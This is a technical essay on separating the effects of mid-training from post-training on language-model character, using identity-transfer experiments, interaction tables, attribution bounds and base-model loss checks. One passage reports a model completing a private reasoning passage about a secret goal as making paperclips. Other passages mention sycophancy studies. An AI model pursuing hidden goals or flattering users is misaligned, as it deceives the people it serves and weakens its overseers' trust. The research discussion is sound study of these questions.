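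Across the nine base models in the experiment, the effect was stronger in those with later training-data cutoffs. Training on GPT-4o's answers significantly increased claims to be GPT in every model except Pythia, an early open model. Claude's name began to transfer with Olmo 3, and Gemini's only with the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models. This is probably because later web text contains more AI writing and more discussion of particular assistants. Olmo 3's pretraining data has 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT but only 65,831 of DeepSeek, and fine-tuning Olmo 3 on DeepSeek's answers transferred little of DeepSeek's identity.

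The nine models also differ in size, developer and data mix, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff. Larger models showed more transfer in some families, and the researchers ran each setup only once. The contrast between Claude's answers and human-written ones within a single base model is much stronger evidence than the trend across models.

If the explanation is right, refreshing a base with newer web text could change how it responds to the same post-training. Suppose a developer has a base trained on text up to 2022, continues pretraining one copy on web pages from 2023 to 2026, and then fine-tunes both on the same answers, some of them written by Claude with all names removed. The older base might pick up only Claude's phrasing and layout, while the refreshed one might also start calling itself Claude. Nobody in this experiment tested that prediction directly by refreshing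 a base.

In a product, the developer would probably hide the effect by training the assistant to give its correct name, as JetBrains did when Mellum 2's outputs named Google as its developer. The finished assistants in the experiment varied a lot in how easily they changed identity, and some hardly changed. An assistant that names its developer correctly may therefore still have a base model with strong associations to another company's model.

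The change of name also seems shallow. After training on Claude's answers, the assistant version of a large Qwen3.5 model called itself Claude in 40.3% of its replies, compared with 4.0% after training on human-written answers. But it did not adopt Claude's positions on politically sensitive questions about China. When asked about Taiwan's status, it called the island an inalienable part of China in all five replies, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 called the matter complex and contested.

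### Three possible routes

Training on AI-written text might give a base model the manner and identity of the model that wrote it. The comparison with human-written answers is a controlled test of this for fine-tuning on chat replies. Mid-training mixes also contain plenty of AI writing, even in categories such as mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 rewrite about 7.4 billion tokens of the mathematics in Olmo 3's mix, and had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit threads into 5.9 billion tokens of quiz questions. A worked solution probably shows less of an assistant's manner than a chat reply does, so the fine-tuning result may not apply to mid-training.

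Question-and-answer data might instead teach the base model a way of answering before post-training begins. This route has the best-controlled tests, all on mathematical tasks. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mixes of mathematical text and solved problems. The solutions in one problem set, TinyGSM, were simple Python programs. Those in another, OpenMathInstruct1, also used code but in a recognizably different layout. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers regardless of layout.

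When training had included OpenMathInstruct1 four times, the base model wrote 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's layout and 28% in TinyGSM's. Reinforcement learning quickly moved nearly all of them to TinyGSM's layout. A second base model, trained with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, started with a similar split, but after the same reinforcement learning it used the OpenMathInstruct1 layout almost exclusively and was less accurate. The change in the earlier data led the two finished models to write in different styles, and checking the base models' layouts would hardly have revealed it.

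These models had only 150 million weights. On a mix that led the smaller model to write mostly TinyGSM-style code, a model with a billion weights ended up writing mostly ordinary-language solutions. So the data mix alone doesn't determine which style a model ends up using.

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) mid-trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights. They trained on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then split the training into three branches of about 20 billion tokens each. In every branch, 70% of the mix was web text, mathematics and instructions in the same proportions. The rest was long reasoning traces in one branch, short solutions in another, and both in the third. After reinforcement learning with the same setup, the branch with long traces tended to give longer answers. This resembles Mellum 2's drift towards reasoning-style output, but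 here the researchers had comparison branches.

Data can also change how a model approaches a problem. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5 3B reached about 60% accuracy on a number puzzle after reinforcement learning, while Llama 3.2 3B reached about 30% after the same training. Qwen often checked its work and abandoned failed attempts, which Llama rarely did. The group continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text selected for these habits, and reinforcement learning then improved Llama about as much as Qwen. In a related test, fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones if the solutions showed the right habits, so the model was evidently learning a way of working from them.

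A model's manner includes the length and layout of its responses and its habit of checking its work. These traits are fairly different from warmth or honesty, though, and reinforcement learning on mathematics may amplify differences that ordinary chat training would not.

Newer text could also change what a model predicts an AI will be like. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the theory behind this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, proposing that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, they gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private reasoning passage about a secret goal, and it filled in the goal as making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they think Claude's post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged it.

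On this theory, web text from 2026 could lead to a different Assistant than text from 2020, because it contains years of reports about real chatbots and conversations with them. The closest controlled evidence is the filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which the assistant behaved better when its pretraining data excluded most text about AI. But that experiment removed text instead of adding newer text.

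Interpretability research fits the theory but does not test the effect of a new data mix. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for persona vectors, patterns of internal activity that researchers can add to make a model express a trait. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, the first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, about 13 billion tokens. Vectors from early checkpoints still changed the behaviour of the finished assistant. Mid-training could therefore make the model more or less likely to show a trait such as flattery without having to create it. Humour, however, had barely developed by the end of pretraining, so later data may have more room to shape it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moral concepts were already distinguishable inside base models and that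 post-training altered them selectively.

### The missing test of values

None of these experiments trained copies of one base model on different amounts of ordinary code or mathematics, post-trained the copies identically, and then measured their values.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked where a model's irrational habits of judgment come from. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets and measured 32 biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by base scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. Both scores are low, but the researchers found the same pattern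 in Llama 2 and Mistral models. This is good evidence that the base can still affect a model's judgment after identical fine-tuning. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and in nearly all their training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a mid-training stage.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used a design much closer to the missing test. It applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to two models, only one of which had been mid-trained on agent tasks. The mid-trained model began about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and kept its lead through 20 steps of reinforcement learning. The comparison covered coding benchmarks, so any difference in honesty or caution could have gone unnoticed.

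Other researchers have tested how code affects values, but after the values were in place. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), models learned compassion for animals in mid-training and were then trained on either coding or general helpfulness data. The helpfulness data weakened the compassion, while the coding data preserved it. Later fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions also made little difference in experiments by Tice and colleagues. Both results suggest that code has little effect on values, at least late in training and in modest amounts. Mid-training comes before post-training and can involve tens of billions of tokens of code, so code could have a different effect there.

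The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could train copies of one checkpoint on two lopsided data mixes, like those Ettinger and colleagues tried for Olmo 3, and then fine-tune the copies identically. They could test the resulting assistants for flattery, honesty and conduct in agent tasks as well as for ability. A third copy trained on more web text would show how much of any change came from further training alone.

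Each mix would need several runs, because bases can differ a lot by chance. If scores on a conduct test varied between runs of the same mix with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two mixes' average scores would have a standard error of about 4 points with three runs per mix. A real difference of 5 points would be easy to miss, and a single pair of models could differ that much by chance.

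## What can be attributed to post-training

Without that experiment, most claims about how post-training shapes character rest on comparisons between models that developers have already released. The argument behind them runs as follows:

1. Two models have the same base.
2. They differ only in their post-training.
3. Their characters differ by more than chance or measurement error would explain.
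4. So the difference in post-training caused the difference in character.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but people often check only the first and infer the second from it. That inference fails if the developer made an undisclosed change to the base before post-training. The two models then descend from one base but differ in more than post-training, so the comparison doesn't establish the conclusion, though it may still be true.

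Studies that compare a published base model with the same developer's assistant use a version of this argument in which one of the two models has had no post-training. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compare 120 such pairs and write that "each comparison directly isolates the effect of alignment", by which they mean post-training. They paired models released by the same organization, which is a reasonable way to find pairs but doesn't show that the assistant started from the published checkpoint.

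### Two causes and one gap

Suppose a test scores how much an assistant flatters its users, from 0 to 100. The score is $Y(M,P)$, where $M$ is 1 if the base model went through an extra mid-training stage and 0 if it didn't, and $P$ is 1 for a newer post-training recipe and 0 for an older one. With invented numbers, the four possible assistants score as follows.

| | Older post-training ($P=0$) | Newer post-training ($P=1$) |
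|---|---|---|
| No extra mid-training ($M=0$) | 20 | 30 |
| Extra mid-training ($M=1$) | 25 | 60 |

The developer releases only the assistants that score 20 and 60, and announces only the new post-training recipe. Outsiders see a 40-point gap and attribute all of it to the recipe.

Someone who could test all four assistants would find that the new recipe adds 10 points without the extra mid-training and 35 with it. The mid-training adds 5 points under the older recipe and 30 under the newer one. Taken separately, the two changes add 10 and 5 points, which leaves 25 points that appear only when they occur together. This is the interaction, calculated in the same way as for the cheese experiment:

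$$Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)-Y(0,1)+Y(0,0)=60-25-30+20=25$$

How much of the 40 points belongs to post-training depends on what happens to those 25.

| How to count | Post-training | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| change post-training first, then mid-training | 10 | 30 |
| change mid-training first, then post-training | 35 | 5 |
| average of the two orders | 22.5 | 17.5 |

Each row adds up to 40. The even split treats both causes alike, but halving the interaction is a convention. The middle row can be defended because mid-training did come first, and the new recipe added 35 points to the base that the developer used. But by the same reasoning, mid-training could be credited with 30 points, because leaving it out would have lowered the final score by that much. Giving both causes full credit in this way would assign 65 points to a 40-point gap.

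*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 article about genes and environment, explains why no rule can settle this. If two men lay bricks, you can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin advised studying the table of outcomes for every combination of causes, which geneticists call the norm of reaction.

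In the table's example, the difference between the two post-training recipes would grow from 10 points to 35 if every developer adopted the same mid-training, even though one might expect assistants to become more alike.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that the size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the last assistant scored 37.5 instead of 60. The new recipe would then multiply the score by 1.5 on either base, so there would be no interaction measured in ratios, but an interaction of 2.5 measured in points. Scores for flattery or warmth have no natural unit, so neither scale would be wrong. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, describes a layout that shows the separate and joint effects of two causes together. For language models, that would mean publishing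 all four scores so that readers can choose the scale.

### Which question the gap answers

People who compare two releases may want to know the effect of post-training alone, or of everything done after the shared checkpoint. In the example, the total effect is 40 points whether or not the developer disclosed the mid-training, because the total includes it. Undisclosed steps confound only the estimate for post-training alone.

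That narrower question also has more than one answer. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the standard formula for a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of one cause while another stays fixed. There is one such effect for each value of the fixed cause, and for post-training these effects are the 10 and the 35.

Someone choosing between two products only needs to answer the broader question. A company that wants less flattery can pick the assistant that scores 20 without knowing why. But someone who wants to change a model needs to answer the narrower one. Going back to the older recipe would lower the score from 60 to 25, not to 20. A rival that used the new recipe on a base without the extra mid-training would get an assistant that scored 30, not 60.

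Even the broader question requires a checkpoint from which both models descend. If neither model descends from the other, as with Kimi K2.5 and the published K2 base, "everything after the shared checkpoint" includes all later training on both branches.

### Why more developers may not help

Researchers often deal with unknown differences by collecting more cases and averaging. This works if hidden steps raise the score at some developers and lower it at others. It fails if they mostly push in one direction. For developer $i$, the observed gap is

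$$G_i=E_i+H_i$$

where $E_i$ is the effect of post-training on that developer's actual base and $H_i$ is what the hidden steps had already changed. With more developers, the average gap approaches the average of $E$ plus the average of $H$.

Suppose post-training adds 10 points everywhere, and hidden steps add 6 on average with a standard deviation of 8. The average gap would be about 16 points, with a standard error of 4 for four pairs of models and 0.8 for 100 pairs. Adding pairs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still overstate the effect of post-training by about 6 points.

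Hidden steps probably push in the same direction, because developers tend to add similar material, mainly mathematics, code and reasoning traces, and choose it with post-training in mind. The Allen Institute briefly fine-tuned its trial checkpoints before settling on Olmo 3's mid-training mix, and a developer that plans a lot of reinforcement learning on agent tasks has good reason to include agent transcripts in mid-training.

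Pretraining choices can also depend on plans for post-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how Marin, an open model-building project, trained a model called Snowball. One aim of its pretraining was "optimizing for reinforcement learning", so the team favoured design choices that make the model run faster. This is evidence of planning across stages, but because the choices concern speed rather than data, they don't show that such planning affects the model's character.

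In the invented example, such planning would mean that developers who adopt the new post-training recipe also adopt the extra mid-training. Outsiders would see many assistants like those that score 20 and 60, but none like those that score 25 and 30. However many releases they studied, they could not separate the effects of the two changes, because no assistant would have only one of them.

### How wrong the attribution can be

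Even without the missing cases, it is possible to limit the error. Let $G$ be the observed gap, $E$ the part due to post-training, and $d$ the most that the hidden steps could have moved the score in either direction. Then

$$G-d\le E\le G+d$$

In the example, the gap of 40 splits into either 35 for post-training and 5 for mid-training, or 10 for post-training and 30 for mid-training. In both cases, post-training's part is the gap minus mid-training's part, so it can't differ from the gap by more than mid-training's largest possible effect. The same limit applies to the even split because it is the average of the two.

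If $d$ is 15, post-training contributed between 25 and 55 points. If $d$ is 50, it contributed between −10 and 90, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new recipe increased or reduced flattery. The sign of post-training's contribution is certain only when $d$ is smaller than the gap.

$d$ has to hold under both kinds of post-training. A researcher who tested the extra mid-training only with the older recipe would find an effect of 5 points and conclude that post-training contributed between 35 and 45 points. That range includes post-training's contribution on the mid-trained base (35 points) but not on the original base (10 points). To cover both, $d$ must be at least 30.

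This matters most in studies that compare base models with assistants. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) concludes that post-training largely shapes how easily misleading cues sway a model, partly because most base models rarely follow such cues. Their low scores are a good reason to think the susceptibility develops after the base model. But they don't mean $d$ is small, since an earlier step might have no visible effect until post-training follows it.

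Nobody has measured $d$ for ordinary mid-training data and a test of values. It can be large for documents written to change behaviour. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, differences in the content of half a billion tokens still made a 33-point difference after identical post-training. The bound therefore mainly makes an assumption explicit. Anyone who says that post-training caused at least half of a gap is assuming that hidden steps moved the score by no more than the other half.

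### Does post-training make models less human-like?

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026) is a good test case because its title states the causal claim. The study tested how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments. It used transcripts from 208,021 participants, with nearly 26 million responses, in tasks such as choosing between lotteries or deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. A model reads a transcript and assigns a probability to each response the person gave. Its score is the average penalty on those responses, calculated much like the penalty in next-token training. The best model was a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, with a penalty of 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for the response the person gave.

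Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained counterparts. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every pair. Its average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations over models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models that can also process images. These effects are small, but prompt format doesn't explain them. The main results used plain text for every model because the post-trained models did even worse with their own chat templates. Overconfidence in the most common answer can't explain the effects alone either, because it wouldn't change a model's top choice, and the post-trained models' top choices matched people's responses less often than the base models' did.

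The group doesn't discuss whether each model's post-training started from its published base. The Allen Institute's published record shows that it did for Olmo 3, so the Olmo results are the ones in the study that can be most clearly attributed to post-training.

For other families, the answer can depend on the release. Alibaba's Qwen team lists a context length of 32,768 tokens for the published base of its 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, and the same native length for the first assistant of that size. But a later assistant, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, handles 262,144 tokens natively, according to its model card. Alibaba must have added some training for long inputs after the published base, and it is unclear from the card whether this came before or during post-training. Anyone who compares the later assistant with that base is counting this training as part of post-training's effect.

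Binz and colleagues also count teaching a model to process images as post-training. Some developers do this with a lot of further pretraining, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5. An effect of 0.07 could therefore come from continued pretraining on new text as easily as from learning to be an assistant.

The table applies the bound to the three averages, for two assumed values of $d$ in the same units.

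| Type of model | Measured loss of human-likeness | Post-training's part if $d=0.05$ | Post-training's part if $d=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| instruction-following | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| reasoning | 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| image-processing | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.17 |

Extra training could plausibly produce an effect of 0.10. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of their data, and found that it predicted people's behavior on new tasks better by 0.28 standard deviations. But Centaur was trained on the kind of text that should improve these predictions, and a hidden training step would have to make them worse to explain the result. Nobody has shown that extra training on mathematics or code has that effect.

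The study's claim about trends is easier to challenge. The gap between instruction-following Qwen models and their bases was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The group takes this to suggest that continuing changes in post-training are making models diverge further from people. But the bases also changed between generations. In the invented example, one recipe added 10 points to one base and 35 to another, and a similar interaction could have widened the Qwen gap even if post-training had stayed the same. This objection would hold even if every published base were the true starting point. Testing it would require applying one generation's post-training to the bases of two generations.

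The paper's practical advice mostly holds even if post-training was not the only cause of the difference. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for human participants can choose the published base, since it predicted people better. The group's call for post-training methods that preserve human-likeness depends more on post-training being the cause. If an undisclosed step before post-training caused part of the loss, better post-training might not fix that part.

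### The argument from consistency

Defenders of these studies can reply that hidden steps are unlikely to explain a result that turns up almost everywhere. The best evidence for this reply comes from Shapira and colleagues, who compared model pairs from 23 families. They measured how closely the probabilities each model gave to the available options tracked 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and simple matrix games played over several rounds. The base model did better in 213 of the 235 comparisons that passed their quality filters.

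All seven of the largest families favoured the base. If post-training had no effect and hidden steps pushed each family in a random direction, this would happen only once in 128 tries, so unrelated accidents at different developers are very unlikely to explain the result. The result is weaker evidence against a hidden step that many developers share, such as extra training on mathematics. The 235 comparisons also aren't independent, since 97 of them come from Qwen models. The study's tiny p-value treats each comparison as a separate trial and therefore overstates the evidence.

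Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the prompt format explained the result. Base models still won by about 5 to 1 when both models received plain text, and again when both received the assistant's chat template. The group correctly concludes that the advantage lies in the weights, but the weights contain the effects of hidden steps as well as post-training.

Assistants predicted one-shot matrix games better than base models did, winning 57 of 71 comparisons, and also did better on choices between lotteries, winning 62 of 90. In the longer games, they tended to win comparisons for the first round but lost heavily from the second round on. The group's explanation is that post-training teaches models how people ought to behave, which helps when people behave that way and hurts when they bluff or retaliate. In the one-shot games, the assistants' predictions were closer to the equilibrium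 that game theory recommends (an average correlation of 0.41, against 0.28 for the base models). General damage from further training wouldn't produce this pattern, but a hidden training step with a lot of textbooks and worked mathematics might, so post-training isn't the only possible explanation.

The OLMo models are better evidence, because the Allen Institute publishes the checkpoints between stages. If hidden steps caused most of the base models' advantage, that advantage should be much smaller in this family. Base models won 16 of 19 OLMo comparisons (84%) and 197 of 216 in the other families (91%). With only 19 comparisons, that difference could easily be chance. Together with Binz and colleagues' Olmo results, this is good evidence that post-training itself moves models away from how people behave in such tasks. The consistency argument therefore holds for the direction of the effect,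 but it is little help in estimating the effect's size at developers that don't publish their checkpoints, or in judging whether newer post-training is worse.

### Starting every model from one checkpoint

The simplest way to isolate post-training is to start every version from the same weights. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) studies how training towards one viewpoint affects a model's ability to express others, using six reinforcement-learning runs for each of six topics. The six runs on a topic start from the same model, so they share all its earlier training. They also use the same questions, prompts and answer options, and differ only in the reward model that grades the answers.

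For the same reason, the starting model doesn't have to be a base model in the strict sense. In one part of the study, "the base model" is GPT-4.1 mini, a finished assistant, which was then fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. A comparison between two fine-tuned versions is still valid, but it shows what the new training did to an assistant, and the same training might affect a text predictor differently.

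An experiment that starts from a single checkpoint measures the effect of post-training on that checkpoint only. To learn whether another base would respond the same way, researchers need a crossed design, in which every base gets every kind of post-training.

Itzhak and colleagues studied irrational judgment in fine-tuned versions of OLMo and T5, which differed in both base and fine-tuning data. On one test of belief bias, the habit of letting prior beliefs affect judgments about logic, both bases scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. These results alone couldn't show whether the base or the data was responsible for the difference. The group therefore also fine-tuned each base on the other's data, using three random seeds for every combination, and traced the biases mainly to the base.

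They considered a more direct test, pretraining copies of one model on different bodies of text and then fine-tuning them identically, but called it costly and unrealistic. The same test is much cheaper for mid-training because the copies can share all of their general pretraining.

The trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues includes a grid of this kind. The table shows how often versions of GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter when it conflicted with the lowest price. The control base was trained on unrelated text.

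| Fine-tuning examples | Control base | Base trained on charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| 98% ambiguous, 2% favouring the lowest price | 5% | 13% |
| all ambiguous | 37% | 90% |
| all favouring the charter | 98% | 98% |

Removing the 2% of contrary examples raised charter choices by 32 points on the control base and 77 on the base trained on the documents, an interaction of 45 points. Replacing the whole set with examples that favour the charter raised them by 93 and 85 points, an interaction of −8. So the documents made the model respond more to the first change in fine-tuning and slightly less to the second. The sign of the interaction depends on which two fine-tuning sets a researcher compares, which illustrates Lewontin's warning that an analysis of interacting causes holds only for the conditions sampled.

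Crossed designs also need more training runs, because an interaction combines the noise of four results. In the earlier example, with three runs per mix, the difference between two mixes had a standard error of about 4 points. An interaction would have a standard error of about 6 points, and reducing it to 4 would take twice as many runs per cell. Baines and colleagues used single runs, which are enough to detect an effect of 45 points but not to be sure of one of −8 points.

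### Grafting

Few outsiders can repeat a commercial developer's post-training, so they can't apply it to a second base. Grafting, which Baines and colleagues used in their reinforcement-learning comparison, gets around this. They trained Google's published Gemma 4 base on their charter documents, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added those changes to Google's finished assistant:

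$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\theta_{\text{assistant}}+(\theta_{\text{mid-trained}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

The control was made in the same way from unrelated text. Both versions contain Google's post-training, including any hidden steps, so that post-training can't explain a difference between them. A difference could still come from the amount of text, since the charter graft came from 190 million tokens and the control from 50 million.

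Grafting assumes that post-training would have changed the weights in the same way after different mid-training. This leaves out the mechanism proposed for the cheese experiment, because Google's post-training was done without the documents, so they couldn't influence its effect. They can influence only the effect of fine-tuning done after the graft. Grafting is therefore a good way to test what extra text does to a given assistant, but a worse way to test what would have happened if the developer had used that text before post-training.

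Grafting cannot recover a hidden training step either. Subtracting a published base's weights from its assistant's weights isolates the change from post-training only if the assistant started from that checkpoint. If it started from a later one, the difference also includes the training in between.

### Publishing the whole lineage

When a developer publishes a model's lineage, the full record of its checkpoints and training steps, outsiders can check whether two models differ only in post-training and measure the effect of each stage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used the OLMo 2 checkpoints to study branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations a model has at each step. In story writing, supervised fine-tuning reduced branching factor by 42.3% in the 7-billion-weight model, and preference training reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-weight model, the reductions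 were 14.9% and 25.6%. Without the intermediate checkpoints, researchers would have seen only that both assistants were less varied than their base models.

Marin goes further by working in public during training. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the project trained a model with 32 billion weights "entirely in the open", with one person keeping the run going on most days. For Snowball, which came out in October 2026, Feuer reports that the team tracked more than 100 post-trained versions, each with its data, code and design decisions. The released model's own lineage has 14 models and 15 connections, two more than a simple chain would have, because merging models adds connections. Phrases such as "post-trained from Snowball's base" would leave out most of this history.

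A record of the steps lets other people produce the missing cells of the table themselves. They can start from any published checkpoint, change one stage and keep the rest the same. This works better if runs are reproducible. Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* describes reproducibility as a core goal of Marin, even when a run stops and resumes on different machines.

Marin has already made two versions of its 32-billion-weight base model, using different cooldowns (the project's name for annealing phases) called Bison and Mantis. Marin reports that the Mantis version did much better in coding and mathematics and about as well on general language tests. Giving both versions the same two kinds of post-training would produce all four combinations needed to test how mid-training and post-training affect flattery or honesty, using mid-training data that nobody wrote to change a model's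 character.

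## How outsiders can test a "same base" claim

Few developers publish as much as Marin. For a closed model, outsiders usually have only its price, stated knowledge cutoff and answers, although OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published some loss figures. If the weights are public, statistical tests can show whether two models have a common ancestor. These methods are better at refuting a "same base" claim than confirming one, and all of them can miss an undisclosed training step between a shared ancestor and post-training.

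### Knowledge cutoffs and prices

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Developers often publish it, and outsiders can check it by asking the model about dated events with web search switched off. If a model correctly answers 80% of questions about events up to May and 30% about events from June onwards, its data probably ends around May.

The AI Futures Project relied on knowledge cutoffs in its 2025 reconstruction of OpenAI's models because it doubted that post-training could move the cutoff. That is reasonable, but a developer can put a few recent facts into fine-tuning examples. Good knowledge of a whole extra year is much stronger evidence of new pretraining than a handful of correct answers about recent events.

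A later cutoff shows that the developer added new data, but not how. A base trained from scratch and an old base with continued pretraining can have the same cutoff. An unchanged cutoff doesn't rule out extra training, because mathematics, old books and invented stories about AI contain no recent facts. A developer could add documents like those used by Tice and colleagues without changing the cutoff.

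Two separately trained bases can also share a cutoff if the developer collected the data for both at the same time. OpenAI lists June 2024 as the cutoff for both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models that it trained on text alone.

The AI Futures Project's other clue was the price developers pay per token. Larger models cost more to run, so models with similar prices are probably similar in size. Price is only a rough guide, however. GPT-4.5's output cost about 15 times as much as GPT-4o's, but the group estimated GPT-4.5 was only about five times as large. It thought running costs grow faster than size and OpenAI had added a markup to discourage heavy use.

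Outsiders can't detect mid-training from a model's price, because further training changes the values of the weights but not their number, so the model costs as much to run afterwards as before. A very different price may suggest a base of a different size, but a similar price is consistent with any amount of extra training.

### The two o3 models

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, decided in February 2025 not to release it separately, and reversed that decision in April. The released o3 has a listed knowledge cutoff of June 2024, the same as GPT-4.1's, while GPT-4o's is October 2023. By the AI Futures Project's reasoning, this makes GPT-4.1 a much better candidate than the original GPT-4o for the released model's base.

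The base of the December model is harder to infer, because the public never got to use it. The group's best guess was GPT-4o, possibly a newer version. It thought GPT-4.5 was less likely, because of press rumours and because post-training such a large model would have taken a lot of compute in a short time.

The gap between the two models' benchmark scores doesn't show that their bases differed, since a single set of weights could score very differently depending on how much compute it uses. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, the December model used about 100 times as much compute as the April one, and in its highest-compute setting it made 1,024 attempts at each task.

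OpenAI's statement to ARC-AGI confirmed only that the released o3 was a different model. No confirmation of either o3 model's base has turned up, and outsiders still disagree about how GPT-4.1 relates to GPT-4o. If OpenAI made GPT-4.1 by continuing to pretrain GPT-4o's base on newer text, the two o3 models would share an ancestor, and their cutoffs would look the same as if they didn't.

### Base-model loss

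A more direct measurement is the base model's log-perplexity on text kept out of training, which shows how well the model predicts that text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, log-perplexity is the average penalty per token that next-token training minimizes.

Suppose a line of code continues with the three tokens "total", "/" and "count", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity on those tokens is

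$$-\frac{\ln 0.25+\ln 0.5+\ln 0.8}{3}=\frac{1.386+0.693+0.223}{3}\approx 0.77$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 46% would get the same score. Lower scores are better.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published such figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) to encourage AI companies to set shared safety limits based partly on loss. He gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and more than 45% for the correct token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13 models in the data, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that.

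Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. This is the main reason to use it when testing a "same base" claim, since it describes the base model separately from the assistant's manner.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's figures, although the models came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score similarly. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

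In 2025 the AI Futures Project's leading guess was that GPT-5 was GPT-4.5, or a new base of similar size, with more post-training. In the same figures, GPT-5.2's base scored close to GPT-4's and worse than GPT-4.5's, so GPT-5.2 at least was probably not built on GPT-4.5. These scores are a useful check on inferences from cutoffs and prices, but they are OpenAI's own measurements and outsiders can't repeat them.

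### Why equal loss doesn't prove a shared base

Their similar scores don't prove that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have the same base. In the three-token example, a second model that gave the tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 would also score 0.77, although the two models disagree about the first and last tokens. An average over a large test hides many more such disagreements.

Cursor's measurements show that models from different companies can have similar scores. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor compared possible base models on its private code before training Composer 2. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had a total penalty of 13.81 million and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had 14.11 million, a difference of about 2%.

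A difference in loss is more informative. Running one checkpoint twice on the same text should give the same loss except for tiny rounding differences, so a clear gap means there are two checkpoints. Both may still come from one pretraining run. When Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on mostly code, the loss on Cursor's codebase fell steadily. A similar stage at OpenAI could lower the loss on OpenAI's code without a new base.

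Loss figures alone wouldn't show whether a base is new or updated, but other evidence can help. *gw's Shortform* (2026) links the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss to a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, which sounds more like a new base than a light refresh.

A test on code can also miss training that affects a model's character. The documents Tice and colleagues used hardly changed ordinary ability scores, and they probably would not have changed the loss on a software company's codebase much either.

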